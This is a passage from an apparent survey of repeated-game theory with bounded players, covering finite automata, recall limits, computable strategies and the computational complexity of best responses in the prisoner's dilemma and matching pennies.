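The converse fails, because an automaton can remember one old fact and forget everything since. Ben-Porath gives an example in which a player begins by cooperating. If the opponent defects in round 1, the player defects forever. If the opponent's first defection comes later, the player defects only until the opponent cooperates again, and then starts afresh. Suppose the opponent defects for 1,000 rounds in a row and then cooperates. The player has to know whether the defections began in round 1, and can't tell from the last 1,000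 rounds. The same problem arises for any fixed number of rounds, so the strategy has infinite recall, even though its automaton is tiny. Ben-Porath puts its size at three states, but it has four distinct continuations: the opening, ordinary cooperation, temporary punishment and permanent punishment.

### Cooperation when the last round is known

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players with unlimited states defect throughout. A limit on states can change this. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and each player has between 2 and 99 states. Two players using grim trigger cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. One of them could earn 302 by defecting only in the last round, but counting to that round takes 100 states. With 99 states, a player can at best defect from round 99 on, which earns 3 × 98 + 5 + 1 = 300. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of strategies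 is an equilibrium.

This argument fails once both players have 100 states and can count to the end. Neyman proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the T-round game has an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 10, each player averages at least 2.9 per round in this equilibrium, even if both can have up to T^10 states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

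The equilibrium works because the players have to recognise and act on a random sequence of moves at the start of the game, which uses up the states they would otherwise need for counting.

In a simplified example, T = 1,000 and one player has a limit of slightly over a million states. There are 10,000 possible schedules of play, each a repeating cycle of 100 rounds of cooperation with a few defections in different positions. The opponent picks a schedule at random before the game and announces it through its first 14 moves, which are enough to distinguish 2^14 = 16,384 schedules. From then on the player has to follow that schedule, and the opponent punishes any mistake by defecting for the rest of the game. Because the player doesn't know in advance which schedule will come up, its automaton has to contain all 10,000. At 100 states each, they take up a million states.

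To defect profitably in the last round under even one schedule, the player would have to count almost 1,000 rounds instead of repeating a loop of 100. This takes nearly 900 extra states, so the player would have to give up nine other schedules. It would gain about 2 points in one game out of 10,000, but in nine out of 10,000 it would fail to follow the schedule and lose about 2 points a round for nearly the whole game.

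It is enough that one player can't count the rounds. The opponent may still defect in round 1,000, but the first player can't take advantage of this by defecting in round 999, so backward induction stops after one step. Neyman later proved that cooperation is possible in long games as long as the smaller of the two limits grows without bound and its logarithm becomes negligible compared with T, however large the other limit is.

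The logarithm appears because an opening that distinguishes N schedules takes about log2 N rounds. If the players' limits are exponential in T, an opening long enough to fill their states would take up a substantial part of the game. A player never needs more than 2^T − 1 states for a T-round game, one for each sequence of moves the opponent can have made. Neyman shows that once all limits exceed a certain exponential function of T, the restricted game has the same equilibrium payoffs as the unrestricted one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect throughout.

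These theorems have two limitations as an explanation of why people cooperate. They hold only when the number of rounds, T, is sufficiently large, so they don't guarantee a cooperative equilibrium of this kind for a particular number, such as 100. They also show only that cooperation is possible, since two players who always defect are still in equilibrium.

### How much larger must an automaton be to win?

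In Wolfram's tournaments, a few additional states gave a large advantage at matching pennies. Ben-Porath asks what happens when both automata are large and the player with the smaller one defends as well as possible. A player who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average against anyone. Since an automaton can't toss coins, the player can toss them beforehand and use the results to choose an automaton.

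Suppose player 1 has n states. It tosses a coin n times to choose a cycle of n moves, then repeats that cycle forever. Player 2 knows this but doesn't know the cycle. To win every round after the first n, player 2 has to record the n moves as they come up and then play against them. Each of the 2^n possible cycles calls for different play afterwards, so by the continuation theorem player 2 needs at least 2^n states.

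Ben-Porath proves that extra states are almost useless to player 2 in the long run unless it has something like that many. If the logarithm of player 2's number of states becomes negligible compared with n, its average winnings go to zero as n grows. Suppose n is 1,000 and player 2 has a million states. Player 2's automaton starts each cycle in one of those states, and from any given state its moves amount to 1,000 guesses about independent coin tosses. By a standard probability bound, the chance of guessing at least 60% of them correctly is at most e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. With a million possible starting states, the chance that any of them does so well is at most about 1 in 500. Player 2 therefore wins little more than 0.2 points per round on average, despite having 1,000 times as many states as player 1. With a larger n, the same argument gives a smaller margin.

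In the other direction, Ben-Porath shows that a sufficiently large automaton can first identify its opponent and then beat it in every later round. His construction requires more states than n times the number of n-state strategies. Neyman reduces this to any exponential function of n with a base greater than the number of player 1's moves, which here means slightly more than 2^n states. In 1997 he left open what happens when the number of player 2's states is a smaller exponential function of n. Ehud Lehrer had already found a similar threshold in 1988 for bounded recall, which counts remembered rounds instead of states.

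Whether an exponential advantage is prohibitive depends on the unit. An automaton with m states has log2 m bits of working memory, so when n is 1,000, 2^1000 states amount to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Player 1 needs about 10 bits to keep its place in the cycle. In terms of bits, Ben-Porath's theorem means that a player must have enough memory to store roughly the opponent's whole cycle in order to exploit it. This is much less surprising than the result in states, and any computer has enough memory to do it for this n.

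The defence also depends on choosing an automaton at random, which adds nothing to a strategy's complexity in this model. Players can't do this in Kalai and Stanford's model, and Ben-Porath explains that this is why Kalai and Stanford reach a different conclusion. In the robust equilibria of their model, both players in a typical two-player game use strategies of the same complexity.

Neyman and Okada consider players whose limits change during the game, as when a firm invests in better information technology. They describe a player by a function ψ(t), the number of the player's available strategies that an opponent could tell apart within the first t rounds. ψ(t) eventually stops growing for a player with a fixed number of states. In a game with two moves each, ψ(t) is 2^t for a player who can play any sequence of moves but can't react to the opponent, and 2^(2^t − 1) for an unlimited player.

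Neyman and Okada then let such a player face an unlimited opponent. In matching pennies, a player with a fixed number of states eventually loses every round, because the opponent can work out which of the player's finitely many strategies is in use. A player with 2^t available sequences can toss a coin every round and break even. Between these extremes, they bound the player's guaranteed payoff in terms of the growth rate of ψ. For example, a player who tosses a coin in odd rounds and always plays the same move in even rounds has about 2^(t/2) sequences and loses half a point per round on average. Their bound implies that no set of strategies growing at this rate can guarantee more.

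With bounded recall, the player's memory needs to grow only very slowly. A player who remembers at least K log t rounds in round t, for a certain constant K, can break even in the long run against an opponent who remembers everything. A player who remembers fewer than a certain smaller multiple of log t rounds can guarantee no more than a fully predictable player could. Logarithmic memory is enough because the player can work out the current round from the moves it remembers. In a random sequence of a million moves, the chance that some stretch of 50 moves occurs twice is less than 1 in 2,000, so a player who remembers its last 50 moves can almost always tell where it is in the sequence and what comes next.

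### Players who prefer fewer states

A fixed limit on the number of states does not distinguish between a player who uses every available state and one who uses two. Rubinstein's players, by contrast, want the highest possible average payoff in an infinitely repeated game, and between two automata that earn the same they prefer the one with fewer states. This amounts to an infinitesimal penalty for every state a player keeps, whether or not it is ever used. Models with a positive penalty for memory extend the same idea.

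Even this slight preference rules out the standard cooperative equilibrium. When two grim triggers meet, neither ever enters its punishment state. Either player could therefore drop that state, leaving a one-state automaton that always cooperates, and earn exactly as much. But then the other player would do better by always defecting. The same argument applies to two tit-for-tat players.

A threat can survive only if the player also needs the states that carry it out for ordinary play. In Rubinstein's version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player −1. Suppose the players take turns being the lone defector, which gives each an average of 1. Each has two states, "collect" and "pay". In the collect state the player defects, and switches to pay only when the opponent cooperates. In the pay state it cooperates, then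 returns to collect whatever the opponent does. The punishment needs no extra state, because if the opponent refuses to pay, the player stays in the collect state and both get 0 until the opponent cooperates.

Rubinstein also requires that neither player should want to switch to a different automaton later in the game. Under this condition, he proves that the only possible long-run outcomes are permanent mutual defection or a mixture of the two one-sided outcomes that gives each player an average payoff above 0, so the players can never achieve the cooperative payoff of 2 each.

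In 1988 Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu dropped the requirement about later switching. Hubie Chen reports that in the prisoner's dilemma this also allows mixtures of mutual cooperation and mutual defection in which both players average more than 0. It even allows permanent cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Both players start in the punishment state and defect, begin cooperating when they see the other defect, and return to the punishment state if the other defects later. Each player needs both states, because a player who cooperated from the start would never trigger the other's cooperation and would lose a point every round. Rubinstein had excluded such pairs because both players could discard the punishment state after round 1.

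Rubinstein compares the loss of unused threats to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses. Hubie Chen objects that Rubinstein's players are short-sighted, because a player who drops a threat ignores what the opponent will do next. In Chen's alternative, *lean equilibrium*, a player simplifies its strategy only if the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Two grim triggers form a lean equilibrium. The only simpler strategy that earns as much is "always cooperate", but the opponent would respond to it by defecting, so the player keeps the punishment state.

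Lean equilibrium also allows unequal bargains that Abreu and Rubinstein's theory excludes. Suppose player 1 cooperates in every round, while player 2 repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. With Rubinstein's payoffs, player 1 averages 1 and player 2 averages 7/3. If player 2's strategy stayed the same, player 1 could earn as much with a one-state automaton that always cooperates. Player 1 instead uses a larger automaton that follows the three-round cycle and punishes any extra defection, because otherwise player 2 would defect every time.

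## What does a limit on program length rule out?

The weakest limit on the length of a strategy's description is that the length must be finite. A strategy with a finite description is *computable*, meaning that some Turing machine halts with a move after every history. Most strategies in an infinitely repeated game are not computable, but that matters to a player only if one of them would have earned more than the computable ones.

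### Answering one program with another

In a game with a known number of rounds, a player facing a computable opponent loses nothing by using only computable strategies. Chen, Tang and Wang credit this observation to Megiddo and Wigderson's *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986). If the opponent's program makes no random choices, its moves depend only on the player's own, so a best response over T rounds can be a list of T moves. For 100 rounds the list takes 100 bits. A program can find the best list by trying all 2^100 lists against the opponent's program.

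An infinitely repeated game has no such list. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that under long-run average payoffs, some computable strategies have best responses, none of which is computable. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved the same for discounted payoffs in a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

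Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a construction for average payoffs, described here for the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of two as tests. The test in round 2^k depends on what program k does when given its own number k as input. If the program halts and prints 0, the player should have cooperated in that round. If it halts and prints anything else, the player should have defected. If it never halts, either move is acceptable. In all other rounds the player must cooperate.

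The opponent cooperates until it finds a mistake and then defects forever. It usually can't mark a test straight away, because the program may still be running. So in every round it rechecks all past tests, running each program a little longer than before. Any program that halts will eventually do so within the time allowed, so the opponent finds every mistake in the end. This takes little computation. In round 1,000, the opponent has nine tests to mark and runs each program for fewer than 1,000 steps.

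A best response is to make the right move in every test and cooperate in all other rounds. It earns an average of 3 because the tests are too rare to affect the long-run average, with only 19 in the first million rounds.

But no program can play this way. Suppose a program R did. Then a program Q could take a number n, simulate the match between R and the opponent up to round 2^n, and print 1 if R cooperates in that round and 0 if R defects. Q is on the list of programs, with some number q. If R cooperates in test q, then Q prints 1 when run on q, so R should have defected. If R defects, Q prints 0, so R should have cooperated. R fails the test either way. Every program therefore eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most 1 instead of 3.

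A program can take a very long time to fail. A player who stores the right answers to the first 30 tests, which takes 30 bits, is safe for more than two billion rounds, and each further bit doubles that number. The problem disappears in finite games because a long enough program can store all the answers.

Discounting also makes the loss much less serious. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payoffs after round 100 are worth at most 5 × 0.9^100/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.0013, in total. A program that stores the first 100 moves of a best response therefore comes within 0.0013 of the highest possible payoff, and a longer program can come as close as the player likes. The theorem of Nachbar and Zame rules out exact best responses, but not nearly perfect ones.

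Nachbar and Zame were partly concerned with how players choose their strategies. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but an automaton may be unable to find it. They therefore say that the decision problem is not "closed". A Turing machine can always find this best response, so they asked whether the problem would be closed if players used Turing machines both to choose their strategies and to carry them out. It would not, because a strategy that a Turing machine can play may have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

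Dargaj and Simonsen show that when players care about average payoffs, a two-player game has this problem exactly when the player's highest payoff in a single round is greater than the payoff the opponent can hold them to if the player knows the opponent's move in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs are 5 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors they are equal, since a player who knows the opponent's move can always win. The player can therefore answer any program by running it before each round and choosing the move that beats its next one.

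Some strategies in these games have no best response, computable or not. Suppose the opponent defects until the player's first defection, in round t. From then on it defects in rounds divisible by t + 1 and cooperates in the others. A player who always defects after round t averages (5t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 3 for t = 1, 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99. Waiting one more round to defect always raises this average, but a player who waits forever gets 0.

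These results concern replies to particular opponents, but requiring both players to use programs hardly changes the payoffs they can reach in equilibrium. The *folk theorem* for infinitely repeated games says that players can sustain any average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes produces, as long as each player gets at least what the others can hold them to. Dargaj and Simonsen note that computable strategies are enough to sustain these payoffs when the payoffs are rational numbers.

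Requiring strategies to be computable has more effect when players can make mistakes. *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) considers infinitely repeated games in which one combination of payoffs is better for everyone than any other. It restricts players to computable strategies and adds computable "trembles", or small chances of playing a different strategy by mistake. If the range of possible mistakes is wide enough, only one combination of payoffs is possible in equilibrium.

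### Cooperation between players with short programs

A limit on a program's length in bits can rule out more strategies than a requirement that the program be finite. But it doesn't restore cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma simply by preventing players from counting the rounds, because a program needs at most about log2 T bits to specify the number of rounds, T, and sometimes far fewer. For example, 10^100 has 333 binary digits, but a program can express it as a short formula.

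Chen and colleagues report that Megiddo and Wigderson obtained approximate cooperation by limiting the size of Turing machines, although the proof relies on an additional hypothesis. Chen and colleagues also report Lacôte's sharper 2005 result that players can sustain cooperation in the finitely repeated game if and only if the description length of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

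A limit well below T can help, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and the player's program can have at most 10,000 bits. The opponent requires the player to start with a password, a fixed random sequence of 9,000 moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player does. Because the password is random, storing it almost certainly takes about 9,000 bits, which leaves about 1,000 for the instructions for the rest of the game.

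To defect in the last round, the player would have to drop part of the password to make room for a counter of up to 20 bits. The player would gain a few points at the end but lose about 2 points a round for most of the game. The password takes up less than 1% of the game, so both players still average close to 3 points a round. If the limit were a million bits, a password that filled the program would take up the whole game.

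The player in the example could also make room by deleting other instructions, such as those for a punishment it threatens but never has to carry out. A full proof has to rule this out.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects to cooperation that depends on "exhausting" a machine with a complicated pattern, because such a pattern collapses when there is noise. The objection concerns models with automata, but it applies equally to the password. If the opponent misreads one move in a thousand, a player who gives the right password has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through all 9,000 moves without an apparent mistake.

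The threshold for automata in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* looks far looser, because one player's number of states only has to grow more slowly than exponentially in T. A limit of T² states therefore allows cooperation in long games, while Lacôte's condition rules out cooperation for players who can use programs of T² bits.

This is because a program can use its bits much more efficiently than an automaton's table does. A program can use a single counter with every schedule it might have to follow, while an automaton needs separate states to count the rounds under each one. Most automata with T² states need long descriptions. Neyman and Okada note that the number of strategies with at most k states is exponential in k log k, so most of these strategies need descriptions of roughly k log k bits. For T = 1,000, a limit of T² allows a million states, and the table for an automaton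 of that size takes about 41 million bits, far more than a player limited to programs of a million bits can use.

The two thresholds look more alike if we convert states into bits of working memory. The condition for cooperation between automata is then that one player's working memory is small compared with T. In Lacôte's theorem, the length of the program must be small compared with T. A limit on states therefore restricts what a player can keep track of during the game, while a limit on program length restricts what it can know in advance.

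### Can one definition cover every measure?

Limits on program length and on states have such different effects that Smith's claim to cover many measures with one definition is surprising.

A definition of complexity based on description length can be very general if the theorist is free to choose the language. For example, if players have to describe their strategies as tables of automaton states, a strategy with more states always has a longer description. Ranking strategies by length is then the same as ranking them by number of states.

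We can include running time in a similar way. Suppose every program has to begin with the number of steps it may take per move, and the computer stops the program once it has taken that many. If players write the number in binary, the description length is roughly the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time, which is close to Levin's Kt complexity. If they write it as a row of strokes, one for each step, the description length is the length of the program plus the running time itself.

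With this flexibility, the choice of language is no longer harmless. A fixed translator can convert programs between ordinary languages, but no translator can add the right time limit to every ordinary program, because it would have to work out how long the program could run. A theorist who chooses a language with time limits therefore also decides how much running time should count toward description length, whereas in an ordinary language it doesn't count at all.

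### Short programs that win

A random player can avoid being predictable without storing a long list of moves. One might expect a deterministic player to need a much longer program to do as well, but Epstein (2024), in *Game Derandomization*, shows that this is rarely so. Suppose a random player R beats a deterministic opponent with probability p. Then some deterministic player also beats that opponent, and its description length is at most about

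length of R + log2(1/p) + h,

ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The last term, h, is the amount of information that R and the opponent together contain about which programs halt.

In one of his examples, the opponent secretly writes down a 0 or a 1 in each of N rounds and the player names one of the two. The player wins a point if the numbers differ and loses a point if they match. A player who tosses a coin every round scores 0 on average, but in a long game has about a 16% chance of scoring at least √N. With p at about 0.16, log2(1/p) is less than 3 bits, so unless h is large, a very short deterministic program can score 1,000 in a game of a million rounds. A list of a million moves could also do this, but most such lists take about a million bits to describe.

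The short program depends on the opponent, and the theorem guarantees only that it exists, so the player still has to find it. A score of 1,000 in a million rounds is also only 0.001 points per round. This is consistent with Ben-Porath's finding that a player needs enormous resources to win by a lasting margin against a well-defended opponent.

The term h is necessary because some opponents can beat every short program. Suppose an opponent has a list of all programs of up to L bits that always produce a move. In each round it predicts the move that most of the remaining programs would make, then eliminates every program that would have moved differently from the player. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so the opponent makes only about L mistakes in the whole game. But drawing up the list requires knowing which programs never get stuck, and no general method can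 determine this. The opponent has to contain roughly L bits of information about halting from the start. Epstein regards such opponents as exotic, and cites a postulate of Levin's that implies nobody could find one in the physical world.

These bounds don't include the time needed to construct the player, so Epstein adds a version for the guessing game that limits this time. If the opponent is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, some deterministic player scores √N and has a description from which a computer can construct it in polynomial time. The length of this description grows only like log N. This version depends on an unproved assumption that certain problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved by much smaller circuits, even if the circuits can use some powerful extra operations.

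A limit on program length alone does not limit running time. A program for a 100-round game can contain a copy of the opponent's program and a short instruction to try every possible list of moves. It is only slightly longer than the opponent's program, and it plays a best response. But it has to try about 1.3 × 10^30 lists, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion lists per second. If the opponent's program is short, a limit of 1,000 bits can allow this search, yet it rules out almost every fixed list of 2,000 moves, which a player could follow in about one step per move.

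## How hard is it to answer an opponent whose time or memory is limited?

Finding the best list of moves can take far longer than following it. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) calls the resources needed to find a strategy its *design complexity* and the resources needed to carry it out its *implementation complexity*. The two can differ enormously when the opponent's time or memory is limited.

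### Opponents with a known table

The earliest results concern finite automata. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a player who knows the opponent's automaton can find a best response in polynomial time. The player knows what move the opponent will make in each state, so each of the player's own two possible moves has a known payoff and leads to a known next state. In an infinitely repeated game with average payoffs, the player only has to find the loop of states with the highest average payoff and follow it forever.

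A player facing tit-for-tat can repeat one of three simple loops of moves. Cooperating forever earns 3 points per round, defecting forever earns 1, and alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. Against an automaton with m states, standard methods find the loop with the highest average payoff in about 2m² steps, or two million steps for 1,000 states.

Gilboa also found that the problem becomes difficult if the number of players isn't fixed. The tables of ten opponents with ten states each list only 100 states in total, but the opponents can be in 10^10 combinations of states, and the player's map needs a place for each one.

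A limit on the player's own states can make the search harder too. Burkov and Chaib-draa report that Christos Papadimitriou found in 1992 that a player can find a best reply efficiently only if it is allowed at least as many states as the opponent has. It can then use one state for each of the opponent's and follow the best loop. A player with fewer states has to find the best compromise among a huge number of smaller automata.

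Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, considers a player who knows only the probability of facing each candidate automaton. This problem is difficult as well, because the player must track the state each candidate would be in. Two candidates with 100 states each have 10,000 combinations of states, but 20 candidates have 10^40. Ben-Porath shows that the problem is polynomial again if the number of candidates is fixed in advance. For example, an opponent known to have at most two states has only 26 possible strategies.

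Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, studied opponents who recall only the last k rounds. In a game with a known number of rounds, the best response to such an opponent may need more recall than the opponent has. Tit-for-tat uses only the previous round, but the best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. A player who recalls only the last ten rounds can't do this in a long game, because after ten rounds of mutual cooperation the player can't tell whether the last round has come.

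In an infinitely repeated game with average payoffs, a player needs at most k rounds of recall to answer an opponent who recalls k rounds, and sometimes needs all k. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that k rounds are also enough with discounted payoffs.

Finding these best responses takes polynomial time, but only in the size of a table that lists the opponent's move after every possible k-round history. For k = 10, the table has 4^10 entries, about a million, and the method of Chen, Lin and colleagues needs around two billion steps for a 1,000-round game. For k = 50, the table would have about 10^30 entries. An opponent that looks back 50 rounds could still follow a short rule, but a method that starts by writing out the whole table would be useless against it.

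### Opponents the player has to work out

A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy has to learn about it during the game. In 1989 Gilboa and Dov Samet found a single computable strategy that is a best response to every automaton in which each state can be reached from every other state. That condition excludes permanent punishments like grim trigger's, which a player might set off before learning how the opponent plays.

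In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang (1994) extended this to all automata by allowing a "grace period". They compared the player only with strategies that would have made the same moves during the opening rounds, so early mistakes don't count against it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learning can take exponentially many rounds. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent who defects until the player happens to play a secret password, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. An automaton with 21 states can check a password of 20 moves. There are 2^20 (about a million) such passwords, and a player who makes 2^20 moves can't have played them all. So for any strategy without random moves, some password goes unplayed for more than a million rounds.

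Matching pennies is much easier because the opponent has no reward to withhold. A player who predicts the opponent's move wins one point, whatever that move is. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that runs in polynomial time and learns to beat any automaton in a polynomial number of rounds. The player repeats a fixed test sequence and uses the replies as a clue to the opponent's current state. For each set of replies, the player builds a series of winning moves. If a series that used to win now loses, two different states must have produced the same replies, so the player adds the series to the test sequence to tell them apart. An automaton with 100 states has only 4,950 pairs of states to separate.

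An automaton with random transitions is harder to answer, because the player may not be able to work out its state from its moves. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) reports that finding even an approximately best strategy against such an automaton is PSPACE-complete. A best response may not even exist, including in matching pennies. In Fortnow and Whang's example, a player who waits k rounds before trying to win gets an average payoff of 1 − 2^(−k), but one who waits forever loses every round.

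The same two games differ even more sharply when the opponent can be any program that runs in polynomial time. In matching pennies, a player can list all such programs, assume the opponent is using the first, and move on to the next after each loss. Eventually the player reaches the right program and wins every round from then on. For the prisoner's dilemma, Fortnow and Whang extend Knoblauch's theorem by showing that against some polynomial-time opponents, no computable strategy comes close to the best payoff, even after a grace period.

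A polynomial time limit is also loose in an endless game, because the time allowed for each move grows with the number of rounds played. A player can make simple moves for 2^100 rounds and then spend 2^100 steps on the next move. Fortnow and Whang call this a "sneaky trick" and rule it out by limiting how many rounds a strategy may take to reach its long-run payoff.

### An opponent who checks a formula

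In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and colleagues fix the number of rounds, T, and give the player the opponent's program. The player therefore doesn't need to learn how the opponent plays and can't gain computing time by stalling. The opponent computes each move in time polynomial in the length of the history. The problem is to decide whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against this opponent.

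The problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed list of T moves by playing it against the program. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-complete for some polynomial time limits. Their proof uses the *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

Consider the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

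The opponent defects for three rounds and reads the player's moves as values for x1, x2 and x3, with C as true and D as false. If they make the formula true, the opponent cooperates for the rest of the game. Otherwise it defects. In either case the player does best to defect from round 4 on, which earns 5 or 1 per round. In a ten-round game, the eight possible openings have these results:

| First three moves | Is the formula true? | Total payoff |
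|---|---|---|
| D, D, D | No, the first part fails | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| D, D, C | No, the first part fails | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| D, C, D | Yes | 2 + 35 = 37 |
| D, C, C | No, the third part fails | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| C, D, D | No, the second part fails | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| C, D, C | Yes | 1 + 35 = 36 |
| C, C, D | No, the second part fails | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| C, C, C | No, the third part fails | 0 + 7 = 7 |

The player can earn more than 10 only by finding values that make the formula true. This is easy with three variables, but with 100 there are about 10^30 openings. The opponent, however, only has to check one of them, which takes a few steps for each part of the formula.

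Settling for a nearly best response doesn't make the problem easier. If the formula has n variables and the game lasts 2n rounds, a player who makes the formula true earns at least 5n, and a player who fails earns at most 2n. So any method that always earns more than 2n when that is possible would solve the satisfiability problem.

A formula also helps explain why Ben-Porath's mixtures of automata are hard to answer. Suppose the opponent picks one part of the formula at random and uses an automaton that checks only that part. The automaton needs only about 2n states, because it keeps track of only which variable comes next and whether its part is already true. All the automata defect throughout the opening, so the player can't tell which one it faces. If the game then continues forever, the player's expected average payoff is 1 plus 4 times the share of the parts that its opening makes true.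 A best response therefore makes as many parts true as possible, and finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether all the parts can be true at once.

### Giving the opponent more power

A player with a device that instantly answered any question in NP could find a best response to any polynomial-time opponent. The player would first ask whether various total payoffs were possible until it found the highest one, and then choose its moves one at a time. But if the opponent has the same device, the player's device is no longer known to be enough.

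An opponent with the device can check a formula with a second set of variables, which the player doesn't control. After the player's opening, it uses the device to check whether any setting of these variables makes the formula false, and it cooperates only if none does. For example, suppose the formula is (x1 or y) and (x2 or not y), where the player's first two moves set x1 and x2. Opening with C, D makes the formula true when y is false but not when y is true, so the opponent defects. Only C, C makes it true for both values of y.

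The player's question now has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the formula is true?" Such questions make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP is the first level, and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Chen and colleagues prove that if the opponent has a device for one level, deciding how much a player can earn is complete for the next level.

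In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say that the hierarchy is "closed up to best response", meaning that for any opponent in the hierarchy, some player in the hierarchy can find a best response, but that player may have to be one level higher than the opponent. Most specialists believe that the levels are all different. If P and NP were equal, every level would collapse into P, and a polynomial-time player could find a best response to any of these opponents.

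### Opponents who use standard learning rules

An opponent who cooperates only after seeing a solution to a logic puzzle is rather artificial, but Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove a similar result for an opponent who uses *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η controls how fast it learns. If η is 0.5 and the learner has two actions with totals of 10 and 8, their weights are e^5 and e^4, so it chooses the first about 73% of the time.

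The player knows the learner's rule, which is short and fast, but planning against it is difficult because each move affects all of the learner's later choices. The player may do better by giving up points now to steer the learner towards choices that yield more later. Assos and colleagues show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within cT of the highest possible total, where T is the number of rounds and c > 0 is some constant. In some games, a player using such a method therefore falls short by at least c per round on average, however long the game lasts. The constant may be very small, because the proof relies on a version of the travelling salesman problem for which the known hardness result concerns routes within about 0.2% of the shortest.

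*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of learners who rarely choose an action once its total payoff has fallen far enough behind another's. The problem remains hard when the player can choose a probability for each action in every round instead of a single action, even though the benchmark is still only the best sequence of single actions.

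They find the opposite when one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game the player can guarantee an average payoff v against any opponent. Playing the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round earns the player at least v per round. No sequence of T moves can earn more than vT plus the learner's *regret*, which is how much more the learner would have earned with its best single action. For standard learners regret grows more slowly than T, so this method's average shortfall per round goes to zero. As in Fortnow and Whang's comparison of the prisoner's dilemma with matching pennies, the hard cases are games in which the opponent's choices affect how much the player can earn.

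The hardness proofs for learners use games in which the number of actions grows with T. For games where each player has only two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, Assos and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Guo and Mu that answers multiplicative weights in polynomial time. The opponents in Chen and colleagues' theorem are hard to answer even in the prisoner's dilemma, because the formula is encoded in the opponent's program rather than in the rules of the game.

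### Using the history as a notebook

Chen and colleagues next consider opponents with limited memory, starting with those who can use polynomial memory. A player with polynomial memory can always find a best response to such an opponent by trying every list of T moves in turn, reusing the same memory for each. But Chen and colleagues consider that much memory unrealistic for an opponent, so they turn to opponents with logarithmic memory, such as a small multiple of 20 bits in a million-round game.

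This limit has little effect if the opponent can reread the history, because it can use its own moves as notes. Any polynomial-time calculation can be broken down into a series of simple logical steps, each of which combines one or two earlier results. The opponent carries out one step per round and plays C if the result is true and D if it is false. Later it looks up these moves in the history. Here is how it could check the three-variable formula, defecting in rounds 1 to 3 while the player sets the variables:

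| Round | The opponent plays C if |
|---|---|
| 4 | x1 or x2 is true |
| 5 | x1 is false or x3 is true |
| 6 | x2 or x3 is false |
| 7 | It played C in rounds 4 and 5 |
| 8 | It played C in rounds 6 and 7 |
| 9 and later | It played C in round 8 |

The move in round 8 shows whether the formula is true. The opponent never looks up more than two moves at once, and it only has to remember where it is in the calculation. A calculation with a million steps takes a million rounds, but the opponent can store its place in 20 bits. A player who meets this opponent in a long enough game faces the same satisfiability problem as before.

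### Opponents with N bits of memory

Chen and colleagues close this loophole with their N-bit model, in which a fixed rule turns the player's last move and N stored bits into the opponent's next move and N new bits. They define two kinds of strategy, which differ in how the opponent carries out the rule.

In a *circuit strategy*, the rule is a fixed network of logical gates, which always gives an answer quickly. Its size is the number of gates plus the number of bits needed to describe the network. The gates count as memory because the opponent needs one bit to record each gate's result. Tit-for-tat needs one stored bit in this model because it must cooperate in round 1, even though the "last move" before that round is set to D. The bit starts at 0. The opponent cooperates if the bit is 0 or the player has just cooperated, and then sets the bit to 1.

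In an *in-place strategy*, the rule is a Turing machine that uses only the N + 1 cells that hold its input and leaves its answer in the same cells. Its size is N plus the length of its program. It may take exponentially many steps to choose a move.

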